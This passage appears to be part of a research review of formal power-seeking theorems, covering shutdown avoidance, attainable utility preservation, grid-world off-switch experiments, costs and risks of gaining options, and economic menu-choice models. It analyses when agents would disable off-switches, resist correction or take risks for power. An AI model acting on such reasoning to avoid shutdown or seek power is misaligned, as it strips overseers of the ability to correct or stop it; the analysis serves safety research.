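Tarsney comes close to this issue in considering agents that care about their own conduct as well as outcomes. Such an agent might dislike seeking power so much that it refrains even when power would bring it better outcomes. He accepts that no goal would then be absolutely convergent, because no one could be certain what such an agent would do. But he suggests that the weaker forms of convergence could survive, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems natural to think that an intrinsic aversion to power is as likely as an intrinsic attraction to it.

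The fork example supports his claim. Suppose the agent has a taste of strength t, which is equally likely to count for or against going right. At t = 0.3, it goes right with probability 0.89 if it is attracted and 0.38 if it is averse, for an average of 0.63. In general the average is 2/3 − t²/2 + t³/3, which falls to 1/2 only at t = 1, where the taste alone determines the choice. At t = 0.3, aversion would have to be about three times as likely as attraction before the agent went right less than half the time.

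However, the argument works for tastes and not for most costs. Batteries run down and storerooms need guarding whatever the agent prefers, and these costs aren't balanced by an equally likely world in which owning things produces energy and deters thieves. Tastes may also not be balanced in the systems people actually build, since developers may deliberately train an aversion to power. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random, and that these agents may turn out to be predictably disinclined to seek power.

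### Attainable utility preservation

Designers can also add a penalty on purpose. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers agents whose designers have specified the wrong reward and need a chance to correct it. For example, a factory robot with a faulty reward might break expensive equipment before anyone can intervene. The paper's method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which can be chosen at random.

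Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most discounted reward the agent could get under the i-th of these auxiliary goals after taking action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing for one step. The penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

To stop the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, the designers divide it by the agent's total ability after doing nothing:

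SCALE(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for its main task and λ sets how much the penalty matters.

The absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Designers would presumably like the agent to be better at pursuing the corrected goal, but they also need to be able to make the correction. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, preventing the shutdown greatly improves its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

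Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with an off-switch. Unless the agent disables the switch within two steps, the episode ends before the agent can finish its task. The best behaviour is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. An agent that planned ahead with the full penalty did this, while an otherwise identical agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch.

A simpler version that didn't plan ahead also disabled the switch, despite having a penalty for gains. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step. Because it could still disable the switch after that step, the two actions seemed to leave it with similar prospects. The planning agent avoided this mistake by comparing outcomes over nine steps.

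In these grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative. More generally, penalising gains as well as losses can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalising losses alone would, according to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

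To calculate the penalty's effect on the fork, suppose that doing nothing leads to *a* and that the designers use many auxiliary goals with independent uniform utilities. Ignoring discounting, going right improves the agent's prospects under two thirds of these goals, by 3/8 on average, and worsens them under the other third, by 1/4 on average. The average absolute change is therefore 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 per goal. Dividing this by the average scale of 1/2 and multiplying by λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.45 for going right, and only a quarter of main goals still favour it. If only losses were penalised, the penalty would be about 0.11, and 56% of main goals would favour going right.

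But if an agent that does nothing ends up on the right, going left incurs a penalty of about 0.34, and 90% of goals favour the right. Turner and colleagues intended this asymmetry, because they wanted an agent that would accept being shut down but would not shut itself down. Their penalty therefore works as a holding cost only when the agent gains options that it wouldn't have had by doing nothing. It also differs from rent, because the agent makes a new comparison at every step and isn't penalised again for options it gained earlier.

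The orbit results don't carry over directly to such an agent. Rearranging the rewards for its main task leaves the penalty unchanged, as with the fixed cost on Pac-Man's fruit. Rearranging the auxiliary goals doesn't change the penalty either, because those goals are already random and gaining options still changes the agent's ability to pursue them by the same amount on average. We could rearrange the whole expression, including the penalty, as a single goal, but many of the resulting goals would penalise the agent for doing nothing. The theorems about optimal policies also assume that rewards depend only on the state, whereas the penalty depends on the action the agent takes there. A visit distribution doesn't record actions, so in general we can't use it to add up the penalties.

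### What a count of goals implies about a trained agent

Ordinary training restricts an agent's goals, as a designer does deliberately by adding a penalty. Thorstad's main objection to inferring likely behaviour from orbit counts is based on this restriction. He grants that the counts might be meant as a claim about luck. On that reading, if training had gone slightly differently, an agent that prefers to be shut down could easily have had some rearrangement of its values, and most of those rearrangements would have made it avoid shutdown.

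He answers with an example in which he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rather rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, with values of −150 and −500, the share of rearrangements that favour a crime would rise from one half to three quarters, but the chance that he commits a crime would hardly change. In effect, his upbringing attached a large cost to every outcome in which he harms her, and rearranging his values can move a large cost to helping her instead.

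Thorstad expects something similar of a highly intelligent agent. He thinks that even with training that was far from perfect, it would conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence, he describes asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise the right answer, but not that an agent would act on it when the wrong action served its goal.

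Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't show what the argument they are meant to support requires, which is that agents are likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already pursuing that much power, but not why it would start. Wanting to keep options open also doesn't imply wanting as many as possible. With an upkeep of 0.01, an agent gains by having nine options instead of one but loses by having ninety instead of nine. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

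The best formal reply to the objection about luck predates Thorstad's paper. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent choosing whether to shut down in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad mentions their theorem but concentrates on the original model, which he criticises for leaving out training.

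Limiting the goals in this way may not be enough to make an agent accept shutdown, as a toy calculation illustrates. Suppose training fixes the agent's utility for shutdown at s, but its utilities for n outcomes it has never encountered are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent avoids shutdown if any new outcome is worth more than s, which has probability 1 − sⁿ. Even if s is 0.9, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.65 when there are ten new outcomes. The old lady example is different because Thorstad's values already cover blackmail and murder, whereas training may not have settled this agent's values for the new outcomes.

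But suppose the agent has also learned an aversion that carries over to the new situation and lowers the value of every new outcome by c. The probability of avoiding shutdown becomes 1 − (s + c)ⁿ, which is zero once s + c reaches 1, no matter how many new outcomes there are. If shutdown is worth 0.9, an aversion of 0.1 is enough to make the probability zero. Krakovna and Kramar's approach answers the complaint that orbit counts include goals no training could produce, but its prediction still depends on how far learned aversions extend to situations the agent has never seen. Thorstad expects them to extend further as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. Whether they do is an empirical question about how training generalises, which neither his argument nor a count of goals can settle.

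## Adding a cost for reaching options

Pac-Man incurs a cost for as long as he stays alive. Other costs, such as the price of a ticket or the danger of a mountain road, are over by the time the agent has its new options. These costs of reaching options take four main forms: a one-off fee, delay, risk, and the loss of other options. How much they matter depends on whether a theorem counts everything that happens on the way or only where the agent ends up.

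### A one-off fee

Suppose that at every step the agent on the fork collects the reward of the place where it settles, ignoring travel time. If rewards are independent and uniform, the best place on the right has an expected reward of 2/3 per step, compared with 1/2 for *a*. A reward of r at every step has a total discounted value of r/(1 − γ), so going right is worth (1/6)/(1 − γ) more on average before the fee. The agent gains on average by going right if the fee is less than this difference.

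| Discount rate | Break-even one-off fee | Break-even cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1/6 |
| 0.99 | 16.7 | 1/6 |
| 0.999 | 166.7 | 1/6 |

These fees are large, since no place gives a reward of more than 1 per step. A more patient agent can accept a higher fee because it gives more weight to the later rewards that the fee makes available. Patience doesn't help with rent or upkeep, because those recur for as long as the rewards do.

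An agent that maximises average reward is the extreme case, because a one-off cost doesn't change its long-run average. A cost of 100 averages 0.1 per step over 1,000 steps and 0.0001 per step over a million, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Theorem 6.13 concerns such agents, so it still holds when reaching the options has any finite one-off cost. The theorem compares long-run distributions, and a state that the agent passes through only once has a share of zero in all of them. This doesn't show that the new options are worth the cost, since the agent would be indifferent to the cost even if it gained nothing in return.

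In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues applied this to an environment with eleven states where the agent can stay forever, one of which represents shutdown. Suppose the agent will end up in shutdown unless it acts to prevent this. They concluded that if rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, prevention is optimal for 10/11 of goals, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

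That result is about *Blackwell optimal* policies, which are optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. How close depends on the goal and the cost. If the best alternative to shutdown is worth only 0.01 more per step, reaching it at a cost of 100 is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.9999. Even with an advantage of 1/6 per step, an agent that doesn't discount needs 600 steps to make up a cost of 100, so the conclusion doesn't hold for an agent with a shorter life.

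Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, which cover every discount rate, are much more restrictive. They require a matching toll gate on the other road, just as the fork needed a waiting room on the way to *a*. The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares can require the agent to spend resources to reach an option, but the agent must already have those resources. In the small Bit Universe described earlier, suppose that reaching Region 2 takes one unit of energy. The agent starts with none, so it has to burn a bit in Region 1 to get it. It can then burn both bits in Region 2, but it has only one bit left in Region 1 to change, for a utility of 1. It could get the same utility without going to Region 2, so it no longer has a reason to burn the bits there.

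### Delay

Suppose the agent has to pass through k extra states with zero reward on its way right. Each extra step multiplies the value of going right by γ, so its average value is γ^k × 2/3, compared with 1/2 for *a*. At γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.54 on average after two extra steps and about 0.486 after three, so it is better on average only if the delay is at most two steps. Because the reward of *a* is uniform, 0.54 and 0.486 are also the shares of goals for which going right is better. At γ = 0.99, going right remains better on average with up to 28 extra steps.

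However, Turner and colleagues don't assume that the states on the way are worth nothing. They draw the rewards of those states at random, like all the others. A delay then costs nothing on average compared with *a*, because a step spent waiting and a step spent in *a* are both worth 1/2. They give a formula for the POWER of a state that is k forced steps away from a state s:

(1 − γ^k) × average reward + γ^k × POWER(s, γ).

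If s has a POWER of 2/3, this comes to 1/2 + γ^k/6. After twenty steps at γ = 0.9, it is about 0.52, still more than the 1/2 for a state that offers no choice. Delay can shrink the advantage of having more than one option, but it can't reverse it.

Delay does lower average value if the alternative also offers a choice. Turner and colleagues compare choosing between two states to stay in on the next step with choosing among three after a one-step wait. Waiting is worth more on average only if γ is above 2/3. If the waiting state gave no reward, γ would have to be above 8/9.

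Theorem 6.13 still holds with any finite delay, for the same reason that it holds with a fee. The results that cover every discount rate again require an equal delay on the other branch. Tarsney's agents, like those in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' resource model, lose nothing from the passage of time itself.

### More power for a longer route

A single step of delay can be enough to make the action that gives an agent more power differ from the action it will take. Turner and colleagues give an example in an appendix that we can picture as a road map. From the start, one road leads to an inn, where the agent can stay for good or carry on to a crossroads. The other road leads straight to the crossroads, from which the agent can go to a beach or a mountain and stay there.

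At γ = 1 and with uniform rewards, the inn has a POWER of 3/4, because an agent there can still settle in any of three places. The crossroads has a POWER of 2/3, because an agent there can no longer get to the inn. Going to the inn is therefore the more POWER-seeking action. But each of the three places is equally likely to be the best, and an agent that prefers the beach or the mountain will go straight to the crossroads. Going straight there is therefore optimal with probability 2/3, and going to the inn with probability 1/3.

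The road from the inn to the crossroads gives the inn its extra POWER, but for an agent at the start, no goal makes using that road strictly better than both staying at the inn and going straight to the crossroads. Visiting the inn for one step and then moving on is worth exactly (1 − γ) times the value of staying at the inn plus γ times the value of going straight to the crossroads. This weighted average can't be higher than both values, so the detour is, in the paper's terms, dominated.

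This road counts toward the inn's POWER because POWER averages over goals as though the agent received a new one on arrival, whereas the agent at the start already has its goal. The difference also appears for less patient agents. At γ = 0.9, the inn's POWER is about 0.734, compared with 0.667 for the crossroads, but going to the inn is optimal for only 35% of goals.

Option monotonicity still holds on this map. In the long run, the inn offers everything the crossroads does and one more option, so for every goal the best average reward from the inn is at least as high as from the crossroads. An agent that maximises average reward and wants the beach is indifferent between the two roads. If all indifferent agents choose by tossing a coin, the inn gets two thirds of the traffic. If the agents even slightly prefer to arrive sooner, the inn's share drops to about one third.

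Theorem 6.13 gives the right answer here if we apply it to destinations. The beach and the mountain together include a copy of the inn, so they are more likely to include the best place. The second part of Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the two roads, because the agent can reach the crossroads by either of them.

The example also shows that the results about POWER aren't tautologies. If POWER meant whatever is useful for most goals, the action with more POWER would always be optimal for more goals, and on this map it isn't. Turner and colleagues give another counterexample, in which a very impatient agent (γ = 0.12) has rewards drawn from a particular distribution, and its optimal policy leads more often to a state with no choices than to one with a choice. They argue that this doesn't depend on how they define POWER, since any reasonable notion of power must rank having one choice above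 having none. The link the theorems establish between POWER and optimal actions is therefore not true by definition, and it can be false in environments that don't meet their conditions. These examples don't show whether the real world meets those conditions.

### Risk

Suppose an agent going right breaks down on the way with probability p, and being broken is worth nothing. The right-hand side is then worth (1 − p) × 2/3 on average, which equals 1/2 when p is 1/4. At that probability, going right also stops being better for most goals. The threshold rises to 1/3 with three outcomes on the right and to 4/9 with nine, but it never exceeds 1/2.

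Discounting has the same effect as a constant risk of losing everything at each step. At γ = 0.9, that risk is 10% per step, so a two-step delay is equivalent to a 19% risk and a three-step delay to about 27%. This is why a two-step delay was worthwhile for the agent but a three-step delay was not.

Under average reward, though, risk has a very different effect from delay, because a breakdown is permanent and a delay is not. As with the robot that might break down on leaving its dock, no option on the risky side is as certain as *a*, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies, however small p is.

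If the value of being broken is also random, the average value of going right becomes 2/3 − p/6, which is above 1/2 unless breaking down is certain. Even with a 99% chance of breaking down, going right is better for just over half of goals. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, a state with only one option has POWER equal to the average reward, and no state has less. The agent in *a* already has this minimum, so a gamble can't lower its POWER on average.

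The theorems treat shutdown as one state among many, no worse than the others. A danger can be modeled the same way, though it seems odd to call something a danger if the agent is as likely to enjoy it as anything else.

If the safe alternative offers a choice, a risk of failure lowers the expected value even if the value of failure is random. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, on average, to have one more outcome to choose from.

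| What the agent gains | Failure is worth 0 | Failure has a random value |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes instead of one | 1/4 | Any risk below 1 |
| Three outcomes instead of two | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Nine outcomes instead of eight | 1/81 | 1/36 |

An agent that already has eight options should therefore accept very little risk for a ninth.

Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and faces a high cost if it fails. The fork gives a rough version. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of success, and success would let it have almost any outcome, so the best one is worth close to 1. Not seeking power has a utility drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If failure is worth 0, the agent seeks power with a probability of about 10%. If the value of failure is instead drawn independently from the same uniform distribution,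 the probability is about 55%. Tarsney warns that the hard part is finding well-motivated assumptions about the agent's goals and about the costs and risks of seeking power, and the result here depends heavily on the assumed value of failure.

An agent that is about to be switched off loses nothing by resisting if a failed attempt leads to the same shutdown. It will resist whenever it prefers some other available outcome to shutdown, however poor its chances are. In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) infers from the theorems that a deployed agent would very probably resist correction as well as shutdown. But an agent that accepts correction may go on operating, so it has something to lose if the designers respond to resistance by switching it off. The size of that risk then matters, as it does on the fork.

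### Risking a bad outcome for a stronger position

To show how agents may run risks for power, Tarsney describes an agent that can take position A, or accept a probability p of a bad outcome in return for a probability 1 − p of reaching a more powerful position B. It goes for B if

p < (value of B − value of A) / (value of B − value of the bad outcome).

When A is in the interior of B, as in Proposition 2, this threshold is above zero for every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

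In the earlier example, A gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and B lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability between them. With utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, A is worth about 0.533 and B about 0.603. If trying to reach B risks the outcome worth 0.2, the agent accepts any risk below about 17%.

In this example, a risk below 10% is worth taking whatever the agent's utilities are, as long as they aren't all equal. Moving 0.1 of probability from the worst outcome to the best raises expected utility by a tenth of the difference between their utilities, and if the gamble fails, the agent can't lose more than the whole difference.

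This makes risk less of a deterrent than a fixed fee. An agent with utilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 gains only 0.001 from having B, so a fee of 0.01 would stop it. But it would accept up to a 23% risk of ending up with an outcome worth 0.50, because its possible loss is also small. This result depends on the bad outcome being one of the three. If failure leads to a fourth outcome worth 0 to the agent, it will accept a risk of only about 0.2%.

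If B merely includes A, as in Proposition 1, some agents won't accept any risk to reach B. Suppose A guarantees *o1*, B offers a choice between *o1* and *o2*, and failure is worth 0. An agent that prefers *o1* gains nothing from B, so even a tiny risk breaks the tie in favour of A, just as a tiny cost did. With independent uniform utilities, the probability that the agent gambles is (1 − p)/2. Tarsney points out that the positions are still asymmetric, because no agent would run a risk to get A instead of B.

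### Losing other options

An agent may have to give up old options to gain new ones. Tarsney observes that in a world with many competing agents, like the human world today, pursuing power usually closes off some attractive possibilities, such as "a quiet, carefree, private life".

In the long run, anything an agent can reach after a move was already within its reach before. Turner and colleagues prove that at γ = 1, no move can be expected to increase an agent's POWER, so the most an agent can expect to do is avoid losing it. Staying put, where that is possible, is as good as any move. They also show that if an agent can go back and forth between two states in one step each way, the POWER of those states differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a patient agent, large losses therefore come from moves it can't easily undo.

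In their example of the robot and the vase, suppose the room has three places where the robot can stay. Each place counts as two options, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. A robot that goes round the vase can still break it later, so it keeps all six options, while a robot that breaks it immediately has three. For a robot that maximises average reward, breaking the vase immediately is never better than going round it, and is worse for the half of all goals that are best served with the vase intact.

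Now suppose a key to a second room will soon disappear, and the robot can get to it in time only by going straight through the vase. The second room has two places to stay. The robot has six options if it goes round the vase and five if it goes through, and three options are available either way. Neither set contains the other, because going through loses the intact vase and going round loses the second room. Option monotonicity therefore doesn't determine which route is better under any particular goal, and Tarsney's first two propositions don't apply.

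The theorems that use copies can still apply, because each place in the second room can stand in for a place with the vase intact. With probability 3/8, the best of the eight options is available only by going round, and with probability 1/4, only by going through. Otherwise, both routes lead to it. But if the second room has four places instead of two, the same theorem favours breaking the vase. The theorem favours keeping the vase intact only when breaking it destroys more options than it creates.

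These theorems also don't apply when the new options can't stand in for the lost ones. Suppose that by breaking the vase, the robot loses one place where it could have stayed for good and gains only a patrol that alternates between two new places. If it values one of the three places at 1 and the others at 0, the patrol is better in two of the three possible cases. If it values two places at 1 and the third at 0, staying is better in two of the three. So whether breaking the vase is better under most goals depends on what the goals are like.

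The same problem comes up when people choose an education. Suppose trade school leads to three trades, college leads to nine professions, and choosing one rules out the other. Someone who most wants to be a plumber is then worse off going to college. If the two courses take equally long, college's options contain a copy of trade school's, and with independent uniform utilities the best career is a profession with probability 3/4.

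But if trade school takes two years and college takes four, the copy exists only for a student who maximises average reward. Any other student has to weigh the longer delay against the wider choice. If the years of study bring no reward, the trades are worth γ² × 3/4 on average and the professions γ⁴ × 9/10, where γ is the discount rate per year. College is better on average only if γ is above about 0.91.

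In *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Turner discusses a school leaver who can take a gap year or go right to college. If college permanently closes off some careers and γ is very close to 1, going right away reduces the school leaver's POWER. If γ is closer to 0, going right away increases POWER, because college opens up more careers quickly. To put numbers on this, suppose there are ten careers and going right away rules out one of them, while a gap year keeps all ten open but delays them by a year, and that year itself is worth nothing. The gap year is worth γ × 10/11 on average and going right away is worth 9/10, so the gap year is better only if γ is above 0.99.

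## Cases where extra options change what gets chosen

In the examples so far, a larger set was worse because getting it used resources, took time, carried a risk or meant giving something up. A larger set can also be worse when it keeps every old option and the new ones are free. The new options can change how good the old ones are, which option the agent picks, or how others treat the agent. Option monotonicity rules this out by assuming that an option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives and that the chooser picks whatever the valuer ranks highest. Economists often state monotonicity as an explicit axiom about people's preferences, which makes it easier to see what happens without it.

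### Preference for flexibility

Economists call an option set a *menu*. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. Someone has a preference for flexibility if she considers every menu at least as good as any of its subsets.

For example, suppose a diner is booking a restaurant for tomorrow and is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants will be worth 1 to her and the other 0. A restaurant that serves only one of the two is worth 0.5 on average, but a restaurant that serves both is worth 1. If she already knew which dish she would want, the restaurant with both would be no better than one that served only that dish.

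Kreps adds one more condition: if adding certain items to a menu is no improvement, then adding them after the menu has grown is no improvement either. When there are finitely many items, a ranking of menus that meets both conditions always has the form

V(A) = sum over tastes s of max {uₛ(x) : x in A},

where uₛ(x) is the worth of item x to someone with taste s. Sadowski, another economist, writes the same formula with a probability for each taste, which makes it an average.

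Turner and colleagues also define POWER as the expected value of a maximum, with goals in place of tastes and visit distributions in place of dishes. Their definition subtracts the present state's reward and rescales the result, but neither step affects the comparison because both are the same for every option.

Turner and colleagues' definition uses a distribution of goals to rank states, while Kreps starts with a ranking and works back to the tastes that would explain it. Kreps's diner is also unsure what she will want, whereas an optimal agent knows its goal. On the road map in the last section, most agents skipped the inn despite its greater POWER, but a patient traveller who would discover her taste only on arrival would go there.

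If someone strictly prefers a menu to the same menu with items added, a ranking of this form can't describe her preferences, because adding an item never lowers any of the maxima. A formula that describes them has to subtract something.

### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who plans in the morning to eat a healthy lunch but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. They use two utility functions. The worth of a meal when nothing else is available is u, and its pull at lunchtime is v. A menu A is worth

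U(A) = max {u(x) + v(x) : x in A} − max {v(y) : y in A}.

If she eats x, her utility is u(x) minus the amount by which the most tempting item on the menu is more tempting than x. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret that amount as the cost of self-control.

Suppose a salad has u = 1 and v = 0, while a burger has u = 0 and v = 0.6. The table adds a bean burger, with u = 0.8 and v = 0.5.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu | What she eats |
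|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 0 | 1 | Salad |
| Burger | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Burger |
| Salad, burger | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Salad |
| Salad, bean burger | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Bean burger |
| Salad, burger, bean burger | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Bean burger |

Adding the burger to a menu that has only the salad lowers the menu's value from 1 to 0.4, although she still eats the salad. Neither maximum in the formula can fall when the menu grows, but the formula subtracts one of them, so the menu's value can fall.

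The burger works like a holding cost of 0.6, since its presence lowers the menu's value by that amount even though she doesn't eat it. Unlike upkeep, this cost doesn't grow with the number of temptations. Only the strongest pull counts, so adding a second dish with a pull of 0.6 or less and no other merit would change nothing. An option can also be harmful on one menu and useful on another. Adding the bean burger lowers the value of a menu with only salad from 1 to 0.8, but raises the value of the menu with salad and a burger from 0.4 to 0.7.

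Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with the assumption that combining two menus gives one that is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. They recognise that this could be false if temptations add up, because the combined menu might then be worse than either.

This case violates the assumption that an option's worth doesn't depend on what else is on offer. We can restore the assumption by describing each option as a menu together with a choice, as Gul and Pesendorfer do later in their paper, but then we can't use the formula for option monotonicity to compare any two menus. "Salad from a menu of salad" becomes one option, worth 1, and "salad from a menu with a burger" becomes another, worth 0.4. Each has a fixed worth, so the formula is true of sets of these options, but no option from one menu reappears in another because every option names its menu. The diner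 is still worse off with the burger available.

### The effort of choosing

In *The price of flexibility*, Ortoleva (2013) models people who dislike large menus because choosing from them takes thought. In the 2008 version of the paper, a customer compares three phone companies that differ only in their calling plans. The first offers three plans, the second offers those three plus three more, and the third offers those six plus 34 others. The customer may prefer six plans to both three and 40.

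In the model, a menu's net value is the value of its contents minus a cost of thinking, which is zero for a menu with one item. The value of the contents can satisfy Kreps's axioms even if the net value does not. For instance, if the plans have independent uniform values between 0 and 1 and considering each one costs 0.01, the calculation is the same as for upkeep. The three companies are then worth 0.72, about 0.80 and about 0.58 on average.

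Ortoleva cites an experiment by Salgado in which people had to choose one of 50 lotteries. Before choosing, they could have a computer replace the 50 with five picked at random, which they couldn't see in advance. 48% accepted, compared with 32% when the starting set had 25 lotteries. If lottery values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, someone who always finds the best lottery loses about 0.147 on average when 50 lotteries are cut to five, and about 0.128 when 25 are. So people were more willing to simplify the larger set even though they probably had slightly more to lose, which is what we would expect if thinking about 50 lotteries takes more effort.

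The value of a plan again depends on the other plans, but here redescribing the options can restore the guarantee. Suppose each option is a way of choosing, such as "compare these six plans and take the best". If the customer can do this just as easily when the company offers 40 plans, the larger menu still contains every old option, so it can't be worse. According to Ortoleva, this holds in a model by Ergin and Sarver, where people choose how much to think and never prefer the smaller menu unless something else, such as temptation, is involved. His own model suits a customer who can't easily ignore the other 34 plans, perhaps because she would have to read the whole list to find the six.

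### Mistakes

More thinking may not prevent mistakes. A *softmax* chooser, like the Boltzmann-rational agent in the results about retargetability, picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If its only option is worth 1, it gets 1. If we add an option worth 0, it picks the better one with probability e/(e + 1), so its expected value falls to about 0.73. A second option worth 0 lowers this to about 0.58.

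A new option takes probability from each old option in proportion to the probability that option had, so it raises the chooser's expected value only if it is worth more than that expected value. For example, adding an option worth 0.8 lowers the expected value for a chooser whose only option is worth 1, but raises it from about 0.73 to 0.76 for a chooser whose options are worth 1 and 0.

However, softmax choices don't have to be mistakes. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, show that the same choice probabilities are compatible with very different attitudes to larger menus. The chooser's tastes may vary from moment to moment in ways an observer can't see. It always picks what it wants most at the time, so a new item gives it another chance of finding something it wants. Alternatively, the chooser may have to make an effort to avoid choosing at random,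 and that effort reduces its utility. The table gives the value of each menu on three interpretations, using Fudenberg and Strzalecki's formulas for varying tastes and effort.

| Why the choices look random | Only the option worth 1 | Options worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1 | 0.73 |
| Varying tastes | 1 | 1.31 |
| Costly effort to avoid choosing at random | 1 | 0.62 |

In all three cases, the chooser picks the better option 73% of the time, so we can't tell from its choices within a menu whether the extra option helped it. We also need to see how it chooses between menus, or when it prefers to decide. In Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model, a chooser with varying tastes prefers to decide early, while one for whom choosing takes effort puts decisions off.

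If the choices are mistakes, the chooser doesn't reliably pick the option it values most. Treating the choices as varying tastes restores monotonicity, but only by counting every mistake as something the chooser wanted. That is reasonable for someone who sometimes feels like tea instead of coffee, but not for someone who presses the wrong button.

### Options the agent can't find

An agent may also miss its best option because it doesn't know how to reach it. One example in Turner and colleagues' appendix has an astronomically large number of actions. Its left branch has two end states that are easy to find. Its right branch has three, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action.

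Turner and colleagues adapt POWER to such agents using a function that takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best policy the agent knows about. Their modified measure averages what this policy achieves over a distribution of goals. If the function always returns an optimal policy, the measure equals ordinary POWER.

They consider the agent at three stages of learning. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the averages are as follows.

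| What the agent knows | Left branch | Right branch | Choice of either branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except how to reach the two hidden end states | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

The agent does better on the left with partial knowledge and on the right with full knowledge. So an agent can become more powerful by learning, without moving to a better position.

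The hidden end states don't make the right branch worse, since the agent would do no better there without them. But adding an end state can make a branch worse if it makes the others hard to find. Suppose the right branch originally had only two end states, with half of the actions leading to each. An agent that learned by trial and error would soon find both, so the branch would be worth 2/3. If a third end state were then added, and all but two of the actions led to it, the agent could still reach the original two but would almost certainly never find them, so the branch would be worth 1/2.

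Here the agent fails to pick the best option because it doesn't know how. If we count only the policies it knows, and it picks the best of those, monotonicity holds again. The agent with partial knowledge then has one option in the right branch and two in the left. This correctly identifies which branch is better for the agent, but finding the option sets now requires knowing what the agent has learned as well as the map of the environment. A change that adds an end state to the map may remove one from the agent's set.

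### When someone else chooses

The person who values a menu may not be the one who chooses from it. In a model that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955, a person's present self picks the menu and a later self with different tastes chooses from it. If the later self cares only about how tempting the food is, it picks the burger whenever the menu includes it, so adding the burger lowers the menu's value to the present self from 1 to 0.

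Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, model a present self who is unsure what the later self will want. They prove that this uncertainty can explain any ranking of menus that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula produces. In their construction, the later self maximises v + Au, where A is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For the menu with salad and a burger, the salad scores A and the burger scores 0.6, so the later self picks the salad with probability 0.4. The menu is therefore worth 0.4 to the present self, as before. The same rule gives all the other values in the lunch table.

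Monotonicity fails in different ways in these two explanations. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the diner always eats the salad, but the burger's presence on the menu makes it less enjoyable. In Dekel and Lipman's, the salad is just as enjoyable, but 60% of the time the diner's tastes change and they eat the burger. Since both accounts rank menus in the same way, we can only tell which is right by observing what the diner eats.

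Dekel and Lipman point out that the same reasoning applies whenever another agent has control. The harm depends on how the two agents' goals are related. Suppose the chooser picks from a menu of n items whose values to the valuer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the chooser's tastes are unrelated to the valuer's, the valuer gets 1/2 on average, however long the menu is. If the chooser's ranking is exactly the reverse of the valuer's, the valuer gets its worst item, worth 1/(n + 1) on average.

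Now suppose the valuer has control with probability p, and otherwise an opponent with the reverse ranking chooses. The menu is worth

(pn + 1 − p)/(n + 1)

to the valuer on average. At p = 1/2, this is always 1/2, so extra items bring no average gain or loss. At p = 0.4, it falls from 0.5 with one item to about 0.47 with two and 0.42 with nine. The valuer gains from a longer menu only if it is more likely than its opponent to be the one choosing.

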